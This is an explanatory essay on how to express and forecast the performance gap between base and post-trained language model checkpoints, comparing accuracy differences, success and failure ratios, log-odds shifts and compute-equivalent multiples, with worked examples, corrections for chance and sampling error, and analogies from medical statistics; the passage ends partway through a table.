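# Choosing a scale for the gap between base and post-trained model performance

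## The gap and why its unit changes the forecast

Developers build a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and usually also reward successful attempts at tasks (reinforcement learning, or RL). *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as unlocking capabilities that the model picked up in pre-training. A base model may have the knowledge to answer a question and still fail, because it has learned to continue text rather than follow instructions.

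During pre-training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. A checkpoint from the middle of a run is an unfinished base model, and its test scores usually understate what it could do after post-training. The gap is the change in measured performance from the base checkpoint to the post-trained one. Someone who knew the gap in advance could correct for the understatement, but the gap can be expressed in several ways. A rise from 10% to 40% is a gain of thirty percentage points, four times as many successes, or a third fewer failures. All three descriptions are correct, but they lead to different forecasts for the next checkpoint.

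### Why developers test unfinished models

Part of the reason is quality control. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), on a multilingual European model, reports saving checkpoints at set intervals and benchmarking them on a separate cluster during training. A falling score seldom recovered and typically pointed to a problem in the training data. Mistakes waste more compute in larger runs. *No Second Run* (SII and Xinxu AI, 2026) puts a frontier pre-training run at hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours over several months, and most projects can complete only one at full length.

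Safety commitments are the other part. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine specify when to evaluate, typically during training as well as before and after release, and seven cover elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full capabilities. OpenAI's policy calls for safeguards during development once a model reaches its "Critical" threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. Anthropic's policy, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) described it, called for full testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning. In Europe, companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) accept that evaluation should span a model's entire lifecycle. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin interprets this as lighter tests at trigger points and a full assessment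 just before release.

Base-model measurements also became a policy matter in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a basis for shared safety standards. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that perplexity does not depend on the RL stage, where models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A limit on perplexity therefore leaves open how much post-training will add.

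A developer could measure the result directly by putting every checkpoint through full post-training. SII and Xinxu AI used less compute by giving each checkpoint they evaluated a light SFT and testing the result. The SFT data came from a set of 6.33 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the run's 11.8 trillion. This was useful because the scores before and after SFT moved in opposite directions. Between training steps 159,000 and 210,000, the average base score fell from 61.41 to 60.76, while the average after SFT rose from 66.22 to 66.83. They did not repeat the SFT with different random seeds, so a difference of 0.6 points deserves some caution, though the same rise appears over a longer stretch of checkpoints. A forecast of the finished model still has to allow for the rest of post-training, including RL.

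### The correction, step by step

The usual remedy is to borrow the gap from earlier models.

1. Find a reference pair: a base score and a post-trained score from the same checkpoint on the same test.
2. Choose a scale and express the gap on it.
3. Assume that the new checkpoint has the same gap on that scale.
4. Put the new base score on the scale, add the gap, and convert the result back to accuracy.

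Step 1 requires the same test for both scores, which excludes some data. Subtracting 61.41 from 66.22 in the SII and Xinxu AI figures would not give a gap, because the base average and the SFT average come from different collections of benchmarks. Li and colleagues found a related problem when they compared models. Accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests correlated only weakly with post-trained performance on open-ended medical questions. They address this with a score that ranks base models by their promise. A ranking needs no scale for the gap, but it cannot show whether a model is above or below a threshold, which most of the safety commitments above require.

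Write b and a for the base and post-trained accuracy in the reference pair, as fractions between 0 and 1. The five scales are then:

| Scale | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Points of accuracy gained | a − b |
| Success ratio | How many times as often the model succeeds | a / b |
| Failure ratio | The share of failures that remains | (1 − a) / (1 − b) |
| Log-odds shift | The rise in the logarithm of the odds of success | ln[a / (1 − a)] − ln[b / (1 − b)] |
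| Compute-equivalent multiple | How many times the training compute a base model would need for the same score | C′ / C |

In the last row, C is the compute used to train the reference checkpoint, and C′ is the compute a base model would need to reach accuracy a without any post-training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues defined this quantity, which they call the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023).

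All five fit one template. Let x be the new checkpoint's base accuracy, y the forecast, and g the function that turns an accuracy into a position on the scale. Then

g(y) = g(x) + [g(a) − g(b)].

Choosing a unit for the gap means choosing the function g, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. For the accuracy difference, g(p) = p. For the success ratio, g(p) = ln(p), because adding a constant to ln(p) multiplies p by a constant. For the failure ratio, g(p) = ln(1 − p), and for the log-odds shift, g(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]. For the compute multiple, g(p) is the logarithm of the compute at which a base model reaches accuracy p.

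### One reference pair, four forecasts

Suppose an earlier checkpoint scored 10% as a base model and 40% after post-training, and a new checkpoint scores 30% before post-training. Suppose also that guessing scores 0% on this test and that 100% is reachable.

- Accuracy difference: the gap is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. Adding it to the new score gives 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60, a forecast of 60%.
- Success ratio: the gap is 0.40 / 0.10 = 4. Multiplying gives 0.30 × 4 = 1.20, or 120%, which is impossible.
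- Failure ratio: failures fell from 90% to 60%, so the gap is 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.667. The new checkpoint fails 70% of the time, and 0.70 × 0.667 = 0.467. The forecast is 1 − 0.467 = 0.533, or 53%.
- Log-odds shift: ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.405 and ln(0.10 / 0.90) = −2.197, so the gap is 1.792. The new checkpoint starts at ln(0.30 / 0.70) = −0.847, and −0.847 + 1.792 = 0.944 (the last digit is rounding). Converting back, 1 / (1 + e^−0.944) = 0.72, or 72%.

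The log-odds line is easier to follow in odds. The reference checkpoint's odds increased sixfold, from 1 success per 9 failures to 2 successes per 3 failures. The new checkpoint starts at 3 successes per 7 failures, so the same increase would give 18 successes per 7 failures, or 18 out of 25, which is 72%.

A compute-equivalent forecast requires a scaling curve as well as these two accuracies and the new base score. The curve relates the accuracy of base models to their training compute.

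The same reference pair gives the following forecasts for other base scores:

| New base score | Difference | Success ratio | Failure ratio | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 20% | 37% | 24% |
| 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 12% | 42% | 48% | 41% | 45% |
| 30% | 60% | 120% | 53% | 72% |
| 50% | 80% | 200% | 67% | 86% |

The forecasts must agree at a base score of 10%, since that is the reference checkpoint's own base score. At 12% they are within seven points of one another, so the choice of unit matters little when the reference pair is that close. It matters more as the base score moves further from the reference. No single scale is always the cautious choice, because the log-odds forecast is above the difference forecast at 30% and below it at 5%.

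The choice of scale can decide whether a safety measure takes effect. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a capability level below the one developers consider hazardous, because later enhancements may bring the model up to that level. If the hazardous level on this test is a post-trained score of 65%, running the correction backwards puts the trigger at a base score of 16% by success ratio, 24% by log-odds shift, 35% by accuracy difference and 47.5% by failure ratio. The new checkpoint, at 30%, would trigger the measures on the first two scales but not on the other two.

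### What has to stay constant

A gap of thirty accuracy points is much easier to grasp than one of 1.79 logits (the unit of log-odds), which is a good reason to report results in accuracy. This matters very little for a forecast, because step 4 converts back to accuracy and the reader sees a percentage whichever scale was used. The choice of scale matters in step 3. A scale gives good forecasts if post-training moves weak and strong checkpoints by the same amount on it, and bad ones if the gap varies between them, however easy the scale is to understand.

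A single reference pair cannot show on which scale the gap stays constant, because any pair of scores strictly between 0% and 100% gives a value on each of the first four scales. Identifying the scale requires at least two pairs with different base scores. For example, the failure ratio would have stayed constant if a second checkpoint had gone from 30% to 53%, and the log-odds shift would have stayed constant if it had gone from 30% to 72%.

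Showing that high-scoring base models tend to become high-scoring post-trained models is not enough to validate a correction. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examined eighteen post-training runs on two small base models, problem by problem. Signals available before training, such as the base model's own success rate, captured 54% and 58% of the explainable variance in post-trained accuracy (the part that is consistent from run to run), but only 30% and 24% of the explainable variance in the gain. Post-trained accuracy is easier to predict because it includes ability the base model already had. A forecaster who validates a correction by correlating base scores with final scores will therefore tend to overestimate how well the correction works.

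"Constant" can mean two things here, and a scale may satisfy one without the other.

Constancy across checkpoints concerns one task. The forecaster has a reference pair on the target test from an earlier checkpoint or model, and needs the gap to be the same for the new one. Researchers who monitor training runs face a similar question with probes, which are small predictors fitted to one checkpoint to estimate test performance. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), one kind of probe, fitted at step 200,000, still scored about 0.75 on the final checkpoint, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Another kind dropped from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints. These results illustrate how something fitted to one checkpoint can become less accurate on later ones, though I would not read them as evidence about the gap itself.

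The comparison is loose because a probe doesn't measure the gap. Post-training also has to stay the same, but developers keep improving it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated in November 2026 that post-trained scores on a general capability index rose by about 6.9 points a year among 19 open-weight models with equally good base models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a similar pattern from Kaplan's figures, in which three Claude Sonnet models with nearly identical pre-training results scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index.

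Constancy across tasks is a stronger requirement. It matters when no reference pair exists for a task, perhaps because the test is new, and the forecaster borrows the gap from a different test. Davidson and colleagues convert gains into compute so that ten points on a mathematics benchmark can be compared with ten points on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Gaps converted this way can still differ greatly between tasks. By their estimates, the post-training behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, was equivalent to more than 3,900 times the compute on instruction following but gave no gain on many other language benchmarks. They also leave open how such gains change with model size, and note that prompting a model to reason step by step typically helps bigger models more.

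In an invented example, the log-odds shift from post-training is constant across checkpoints but differs between tasks. On task A, post-training raises an early checkpoint's score from 10% to 40% and a later one's from 30% to 72%, a shift of 1.79 each time. On task B, it raises the early checkpoint's score from 10% to 15% and the later one's from 30% to 40.5%, a shift of 0.46 each time. A forecaster who used the early shift from task B would correctly predict 40.5% for the later checkpoint on that task, while one who used the shift from task A would predict 72%.

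## Preparing the scores before any scale is applied

The formulas for the five scales compare two accuracies as if both measured the same thing, but published benchmark scores often don't. Two scores from the same test can differ in the prompt, in how a program marks the answers, or in how far each is above the score expected from guessing, and any such difference becomes part of the gap.

### One test, one format, one scoring rule

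Both scores in a reference pair need to come from the same items, prompt format and scoring rule. The new checkpoint's base score needs to match them too, which is easy to forget because it often comes from a different team's monitoring run.

Format can change a score a lot. *No Second Run* compares three protocols on one model: perplexity scoring (comparing how likely the model finds each answer), few-shot prompting (putting solved examples in the prompt) and zero-shot prompting (giving no examples). Scores on the same benchmark differed between protocols, and the best protocol for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, changed from checkpoint to checkpoint. The team therefore ran every available protocol and kept the highest score. This is a sensible estimate of what a base model can do, though the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Using the highest score also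 leaves a smaller gap to the post-trained model than using a single protocol would. A forecaster can use either method, as long as it is the same for the reference checkpoint and the new one.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) isolates the effect of question format across 56 base models, using two tests, ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (commonsense). In the cloze format, the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options and the model picks one. At equal training compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about a point at most in the cloze format, but by 11 to 12 points in multiple choice. After both groups received the same fine-tuning on other multiple-choice questions, the multiple-choice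 lead shrank to about a point. Most of that lead was therefore skill at the format, which any model can learn from a little fine-tuning. The multiple-choice gap in a reference pair from an older model includes the gain from learning the format, and post-training will not produce that gain in a newer base model that already has the skill.

Keeping the result for every item, along with the average, also lets an analyst confirm that both runs covered the same items, remove faulty ones from both, and see whether the average mixes items of very unequal difficulty.

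### Correcting for chance and for faulty items

On a four-option test, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. On almost any test, a few items have a wrong answer key or no clear answer, so even a perfect model falls short of 100%. Let c be the chance level and d the ceiling. The usual correction stretches the range between them to run from 0 to 1:

p′ = (p − c) / (d − c).

The formula follows from a simple account of test-taking. Suppose that all items are sound, so d = 1, and that a model can answer a share k of them and guesses on the rest. Its score is then p = k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives (p − c)/(1 − c). Real models also have partial knowledge, such as when they can rule out one option but not choose reliably among the other three. Still, the corrected score is much closer than the raw score to what the scales are meant to measure.

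If a model's score rises from 30% to 40% on a four-option test with no faulty items, the raw log-odds shift is ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.30/0.70) = 0.44. Correcting for guessing changes the scores to 0.067 and 0.20, and the shift becomes ln(0.20/0.80) − ln(0.067/0.933) = 1.25, nearly three times as large. For a new checkpoint that scores 50% before post-training, the raw shift forecasts 61%. The corrected shift forecasts a corrected score of 0.636, which converts back to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.636 = 0.727, or 73%.

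The correction does not affect every scale, as substituting p′ into the formulas shows:

| Scale | Gap after rescaling | Does c change the forecast? | Does d change the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | (a − b) / (d − c) | No | No |
| Success ratio | (a − c) / (b − c) | Yes | No |
| Failure ratio | (d − a) / (d − b) | No | Yes |
| Log-odds shift | ln[(a − c)/(d − a)] − ln[(b − c)/(d − b)] | Yes | Yes |
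| Compute-equivalent multiple | C′ / C | No | No |

Relabelling the accuracy axis changes the size of the accuracy difference, but the forecast is the same once converted back. The compute multiple also stays the same, because it depends only on where the base-model curve reaches the post-trained score.

The ceiling matters most for strong models. On a test with free-form answers, where guessing earns nothing, a rise from 70% to 90% is a shift of 1.35 logits if the ceiling is 100% and 1.86 if it is 95%. The lower ceiling also reduces the failure ratio from 0.33 to 0.20. Evaluators have to estimate the ceiling, d, usually by checking a sample of the items that strong models get wrong.

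The chance level c should also be measured. One divided by the number of options is only a first guess, because weak models can be biased towards an option such as A. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained ten very small models and used their average score on each multiple-choice benchmark as the chance level. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, applied the same rescaling to checkpoints of six open models to compare tests with different numbers of options. A rescaled point equals only 0.75 raw points on a four-option test and 0.5 on a two-option test.

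### Base scores at or below chance

When the base score equals c, the corrected score is zero, so the success ratio divides by zero and the log-odds are minus infinity. Below c, the ratio is negative and the log-odds are undefined. Base scores this low are common. A model that guesses on 1,000 four-option items has an expected score of 25%, with a standard error of 1.4 points, and will score below 25% about half the time.

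Scores slightly above chance are more dangerous, because the formulas still return a number. Suppose a reference checkpoint rises from 26% to 40% after post-training, and a new checkpoint scores 30% before it. The corrected log-odds shift forecasts that the new checkpoint will reach 68%. If the reference checkpoint had started at 27% instead, a difference well within its sampling error, the forecast would be 55%.

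Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs scoring less than five points above chance from their curve fits because those scores were too variable. The same cut-off is a reasonable minimum for a reference pair. Below it, the accuracy difference and the failure ratio still give finite values, but these may not be informative, because a model at chance gets the same score whether it is close to succeeding or nowhere near it.

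Changing the question format can sometimes produce a useful score for a model that scores at chance. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, every model in the Pythia family scored at chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school, college and professional subjects. After the same fine-tuning, the Pythia models followed a very similar trend with compute to two families that had seemed stronger, because their earlier failures were due to the format. The cloze version of MMLU also gave smoother trends at low compute, so a forecaster whose base model is stuck at chance (25%) should try that version first, and then score the reference pair the same way.

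### How the scoring rule bends the scale

Many tests give credit only if every part of an answer is right. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each step succeeds independently with probability s, and one error ruins the result. The probability of completing the task is then P = s^20. A model that gets 90% of steps right completes 12% of tasks, and one that gets 95% right completes 36%, so a 5-point gap in step accuracy becomes a 24-point gap in task completion.

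For two models with per-step success s₁ and s₂,

ln(P₂ / P₁) = ln(s₂^20 / s₁^20) = 20 × ln(s₂ / s₁).

On a 20-step task, the log of the task success ratio is 20 times the log of the per-step success ratio. Raising per-step success from 90% to 95% gives a log ratio of ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.054 per step, or 1.08 for the whole task. Task success therefore rises by a factor of e^1.08 = 2.95, from about 12% to about 36%. On a ten-step task, the same per-step improvement would raise task success by a factor of only 1.72.

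A gap can stay constant when scored by step and vary when scored by task. Raising per-step success from 90% to 95% halves the per-step failures. If post-training also halves them for a checkpoint that starts at 95%, per-step success reaches 97.5% and task success rises from 36% to 60%. The per-step failure ratio is 0.5 in both cases, but the task failure ratio falls from 0.73 to 0.62, and the shift in task log-odds falls from 1.40 to 1.00.

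### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic was central to a debate about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which small models lack and larger ones have, with a jump that nobody could extrapolate from the small models. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the metric. Accuracy on an answer of L tokens (short pieces of text) is roughly the per-token success rate raised to the power L. If the per-token error falls smoothly as models grow, accuracy on a long answer therefore stays near zero and then climbs steeply. The formula treats errors as independent, which Schaeffer and his colleagues acknowledged is untrue.

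"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using OpenAI's GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact-match accuracy, performance on answers of four or five digits appeared to jump, but it improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by how many tokens needed changing. With more test questions, models that had appeared to score zero turned out to be above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that an earlier annotator had labelled emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics. The paper limited its claim to some of the reported cases and did not rule out real emergence.

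Wei, who co-authored the paper that had defined the term, gave the main reply in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Wei pointed out that people often care about exact match. For example, the answer to 15 + 23 is 38, and partial credit for 37 is arbitrary. Scores on some tasks also jumped under metrics that give partial credit. Wei's strongest point, at least for forecasting, was that a smooth substitute metric is useful only if it predicts the metric of interest, and Wei had seen no substantial evidence that any did.

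Later work supports parts of both positions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) followed checkpoints of three models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On MMLU and a Chinese exam benchmark, accuracy stayed at chance until pre-training loss (the average error in predicting text) fell to about 2.2, and then rose. The probability the models gave to the correct option followed the same pattern, so all-or-nothing scoring could not fully explain the jump. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the jump on MMLU also remained when they used the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities. But it came earlier when models were trained on the task. Models rose above chance at around 10^22 training operations without such training, and at about 6 × 10^20 after 64,000 practice examples. This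 matters for the gap because post-training can change the point at which a test starts to register ability.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains that a smooth metric may fail to predict multiple-choice accuracy because accuracy also depends on the probability of the wrong answers, which fluctuates with scale. On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer rose reliably with compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of items. Measuring that probability relative to the listed wrong answers reduced the share to about 40%, and marking each item right or wrong reduced it further.

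Prediction has still improved. Krajewski and colleagues found that the negative log of accuracy falls as a power law in training compute, the same general form as in the 2023 argument about model size. Across twelve benchmarks, the fitted curves predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times more compute to within about two points on average. Because of the five-point cut-off, the fits provide little evidence about where a score first rises above chance, which is the disputed region. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

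In a gap correction, a smooth metric such as the log-probability of a fixed answer is a useful check on a base score near zero. It doesn't replace accuracy, because the forecast has to be in the same unit as the threshold. Log-probability is also an awkward measure for a post-trained model that reasons at length before it answers.

### Sampling error on the log-odds scale

A score p on n independent items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At that score, a small change in accuracy changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. Multiplying the two gives the standard error of the log-odds:

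SE = 1 / √(n p (1 − p)).

With 1,000 items, a score of 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points of accuracy, or 0.06 logits. At a score of 2%, the standard error falls to 0.4 points of accuracy but is over three times as large in log-odds, at 0.23 logits. Measuring the 2% score as precisely in log-odds as the 50% score would take about 12,800 items.

This error carries through to the forecast. If the reference pair is 2% and 50%, the shift is 3.89 logits, with a 95% interval of about ±0.46. For a new checkpoint at 10%, the forecast is 84%, with an interval of 77% to 90% before allowing for error in the new checkpoint's score. Errors of this size can also make one scale appear steadier than another when it is not.

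Correcting for chance adds to the problem. With the correction, the standard error becomes

SE = (d − c) √(p(1 − p)/n) / [(p − c)(d − p)].

Correcting for guessing raises the standard error of a 30% score on 1,000 four-option items from 0.07 to 0.31 logits. The correction is still right, because the smaller error is for a score that mixes knowledge with guessing.

Item-level results allow a more precise estimate of the gap. The formulas above treat the two scores as independent, but the post-trained model usually gets right the questions that the base model got right. Suppose the score rises from 30% to 40% on 1,000 items, with 15% of the items newly right and 5% newly wrong. The standard error of the raw log-odds shift is then 0.06, compared with 0.09 if the two scores were independent.

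### When the count is zero

A base model that solves none of the items has log-odds of minus infinity, even though its true success rate is probably above zero. The common repair adds half a success and half a failure. With k successes in n items, the estimate is

ln[(k + ½) / (n − k + ½)].

When both counts are reasonably large, the added halves have little effect beyond removing most of the small bias that taking logarithms creates. When one count is zero, they determine the estimate, so the estimate and any gap calculated from it depend on the size of the test. A model with 0 out of 100 gets −5.3 logits, while one with 0 out of 1,000 gets −7.6.

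The repair also predictably overestimates the scores of very weak models. Suppose a base model's true success rate is 0.1%, or −6.9 logits, and the test has 200 items. The model will score zero about 82% of the time, and the repaired estimate will average −5.8 logits. This estimate is 1.1 logits too high, so the gap looks 1.1 logits too small and forecasts for later checkpoints are too low. Leaving out checkpoints that score zero doesn't help, because the remaining ones scored above zero by luck, so their estimates are also too high.

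Reporting a bound is more honest. If a model fails all n items, its true success rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 1.5% for 200 items. A post-trained score of 40% would then imply a shift of at least 3.8 logits, with no upper limit. Narrowing that range takes more items or more attempts at each one. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one such method, PassUntil, which can estimate very small success rates on individual problems. However, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts (pass@k) is a different score from single-attempt accuracy, so the two cannot form a reference pair.

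## Differences and ratios of accuracy

The accuracy difference, the success ratio and the failure ratio each stay constant under a different assumption about how post-training works, so a forecaster can choose the one whose assumption fits the test. The formulas below apply to scores already corrected for chance and for the ceiling.

### Behaviour near 0% and 100%

The table covers the usual case, in which post-training raised the reference score. The last row uses the earlier example of a rise from 10% to 40%.

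| | Accuracy difference | Success ratio | Failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range when post-training helps | 0 to 1 | Above 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Forecast for a base score of 0% | The gap itself | 0% | 1 minus the ratio |
| Forecast for a base score of 100% | Above 100% | Above 100% | 100% |
| Base scores with impossible forecasts | Above 70% | Above 25% | None |

A success ratio forecasts 0% for any model that starts at 0%, however large the reference gap. *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson, 2018), a paper on medical trials, calls this a zero-constraint. The failure ratio in the example instead forecasts 33% for a model that solves nothing, which is hard to believe of a very early checkpoint. It can also give impossible forecasts when post-training lowers scores. A fall from 50% to 40% gives a failure ratio of 1.2, so the forecast for a base score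 of 10% is 1 − 0.9 × 1.2 = −8%.

When both reference scores and the new base score are low, the difference and the failure ratio give nearly the same forecast. Huitfeldt and colleagues take a drug that raises the risk of a side effect from 2% to 3%, and ask what the risk would become in a population where it is already 10%. A constant difference gives 11%, a constant ratio of unaffected people (the failure ratio) gives 10.9%, and a constant ratio of affected people (the success ratio) gives 15%. Near 100%, the difference nearly agrees with the success ratio instead. If a reference model rises from 96% to 98%, both give a forecast of about 92% for a new base score of 90%, while the failure ratio gives 95%.

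The two ratios can lead to opposite conclusions. In an example from *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, a paper on medical machine learning, a model detects 75% of cases in one group of patients and 90% in another. The ratio of detected cases, 0.83, passes the paper's test of equal treatment, but the ratio of missed cases, 2.5, fails it badly.

### Spoiled answers and the success ratio

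Suppose a base model can work out the answer to a share k of the items but spoils a fixed share f of those answers, perhaps by leaving out the marker that the scoring program looks for. Its accuracy is k(1 − f). If post-training stops the spoiling and does nothing else, accuracy rises to k, and the success ratio is

k / [k(1 − f)] = 1 / (1 − f).

The k cancels, so the ratio stays the same as the model learns more, provided f is constant. A rise from 10% to 40% would mean f is 75%. A new checkpoint with a base score of 30% cannot have the same f, because k would then be 120%. Either the new checkpoint spoils a smaller share of its answers, or post-training did more than repair spoiled answers.

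Spoiling on this scale does occur. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) scored a small Qwen model on a commonsense test with a strict answer parser and a relaxed one. The share of all responses that were correct but in the wrong format was 38.8% before post-training and 0.6% after. Since these percentages count wrong responses in the total, f was at least 38.8% before post-training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), one RL run rewarded any answer a program could read, right or wrong. This reward alone improved results by about 29% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and by about 11% on average across benchmarks.

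Neither result means that format accounts for the whole gap. In the debate study, substantial gains remained after the researchers subtracted the format repairs. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), accuracy under a lenient scorer, which ignores format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when RL continued for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau. Strict accuracy also reached 40.8%, so by then the model was losing almost no correct answers to format errors, and k had risen as well.

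Published base scores may exaggerate the effect. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) cites a review of seven RL papers, most of which reported base accuracies below the official ones, partly because of format and answer parsing. Halving the base accuracy b doubles the success ratio. A forecaster with access to the outputs can avoid this by scoring both models leniently, but lenient scoring also removes most of the spoiling, which is the main reason to expect a constant success ratio.

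### Rescued failures and the failure ratio

Suppose post-training turns a fixed share q of the base model's failures into successes and leaves its successes unchanged. If base accuracy is p, post-trained accuracy is p + (1 − p)q. The failure rate falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − q), so the ratio of the post-trained failure rate to the base failure rate is 1 − q at every base score. For example, if accuracy rises from 10% to 40%, 30 of every 90 failures have become successes, so q is one third.

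Education researchers know q as the normalised gain. Hake, in *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, defined it as the gain in a class's average score divided by the largest gain it could have made. A class that goes from 44% to 63% has gained 19 points out of a possible 56, a normalised gain of 0.34. In the notation used here,

(a − b) / (1 − b) = 1 − (1 − a) / (1 − b),

which is one minus the failure ratio. Hake judged courses with the same normalised gain to be about equally effective, whatever score their students started from.

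That judgement assumes that what students already know does not significantly affect how they learn, an assumption that *Dynamic Models of Learning and Education Measurement* (2007) makes explicit. *Interpreting gains and losses in conceptual test using Item Response Theory* (2015) describes evidence against it, from measurements in which students with higher starting scores corrected a larger share of their wrong answers and lost a smaller share of their right ones. If language models behave the same way, a failure ratio from a weak reference checkpoint will give forecasts that are too low for a stronger one.

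Averaging normalised gains is also risky. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) lists the known faults of the version that teachers calculate for each student. It has no lower limit, it favours low starting scores, and it is undefined for a student who starts with full marks. A forecaster who wants one failure ratio for several tests should add up the failures before dividing.

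### Sheps's rule

Medical statisticians have argued about the same choice since at least 1958, when Mindel Sheps published "Shall we count the living or the dead?". A treatment that cuts deaths from 2% to 1% halves mortality but raises survival by only about 1%, and a doctor who applies these two ratios to a sicker patient will get very different predictions. Sheps proposed dividing by the number of people whom the treatment could have affected (quoted in Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024, *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*). A life-saving drug can only save people who would otherwise have died, so the comparison should count deaths, whereas for a harmful drug it should count survivors, because the drug can only kill people who would otherwise have lived. By the same reasoning, post-training that raises scores does so by turning failures into successes, which favours the failure ratio.

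Colnet and colleagues give an example from trials of blood-pressure drugs that fits the rule. Without treatment, about 15 in 1,000 people in the mild-risk group had a stroke within five years, compared with 200 in 1,000 in the moderate-risk group.

| Group | Ratio of stroke risks | Difference in stroke risk | Ratio of stroke-free shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild risk | 0.6 | −0.006 | 1.01 |
| Moderate risk | 0.6 | −0.080 | 1.10 |

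The drugs prevented about 40% of strokes in both groups. If a stroke counts as a failure, this is a constant failure ratio with q = 0.4. A doctor who applied the moderate group's difference of −0.080 to the mild group would forecast a risk of −6.5%.

They also use a thought experiment from Huitfeldt's earlier work, in which everyone in a group plays Russian roulette once, with a one-in-six chance of dying. The game can only add deaths among people who would otherwise have survived the study. If 1% would have died anyway, it raises the death rate by 16.5 percentage points, and if 60% would have, it raises it by 6.7. In both cases, the number of survivors falls to five sixths of what it would have been without the game. A rescue process that turns randomly chosen failures into successes would add successes in the same way.

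But *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021), a later paper with the same title as Sheps's, uses causal models to show that the ratio Sheps preferred stays stable only under certain biological conditions. Huitfeldt and colleagues had illustrated this with two examples. In the first, an antibiotic cures only patients whose bacteria carry a susceptibility gene. If the gene is equally common in two populations and matters only when patients take the drug, the drug prevents the same share of deaths in both. In the second, some people can make their own vitamin C and the rest get scurvy unless they eat fresh fruit. Being unable to make vitamin C matters only when the fruit is missing, so the share of people healthy with fruit who would also be healthy without it stays constant.

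Spoiled answers resemble the scurvy example, because a bad format causes failures only when post-training is absent. The base model gets a constant share, 1 − f, of the post-trained model's successes, so the success ratio is constant even though post-training raises the score. Huitfeldt and colleagues note that the two kinds of constancy rarely hold together when the baselines differ. The forecaster therefore needs a view about why the base model fails.

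### When post-training also breaks answers

Post-training can also make a model fail items that it used to get right. If it rescues a share q of failures and breaks a share r of successes, then

post-trained accuracy = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)q.

Huitfeldt and colleagues built their framework on this equation, with different letters. They call the shares that stay unchanged, 1 − r and 1 − q, counterfactual outcome state transition parameters. A forecast that uses both always falls between 0% and 100%. Rearranging the equation shows what happens to each scale when q and r are fixed:

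- Accuracy difference = q − p(q + r). It shrinks as the base score rises.
- Success ratio = (1 − q − r) + q/p. It is constant only if q = 0, when post-training rescues nothing.
- Failure ratio = (1 − q) + rp/(1 − p). It is constant only if r = 0, when post-training breaks nothing.

One reference pair can't separate q from r. A rise from 10% to 40% fits q = 0.33 with no breakage, q = 0.34 with r = 0.1, or q = 0.37 with r = 0.3. These give very different forecasts for stronger checkpoints:

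| New base score | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
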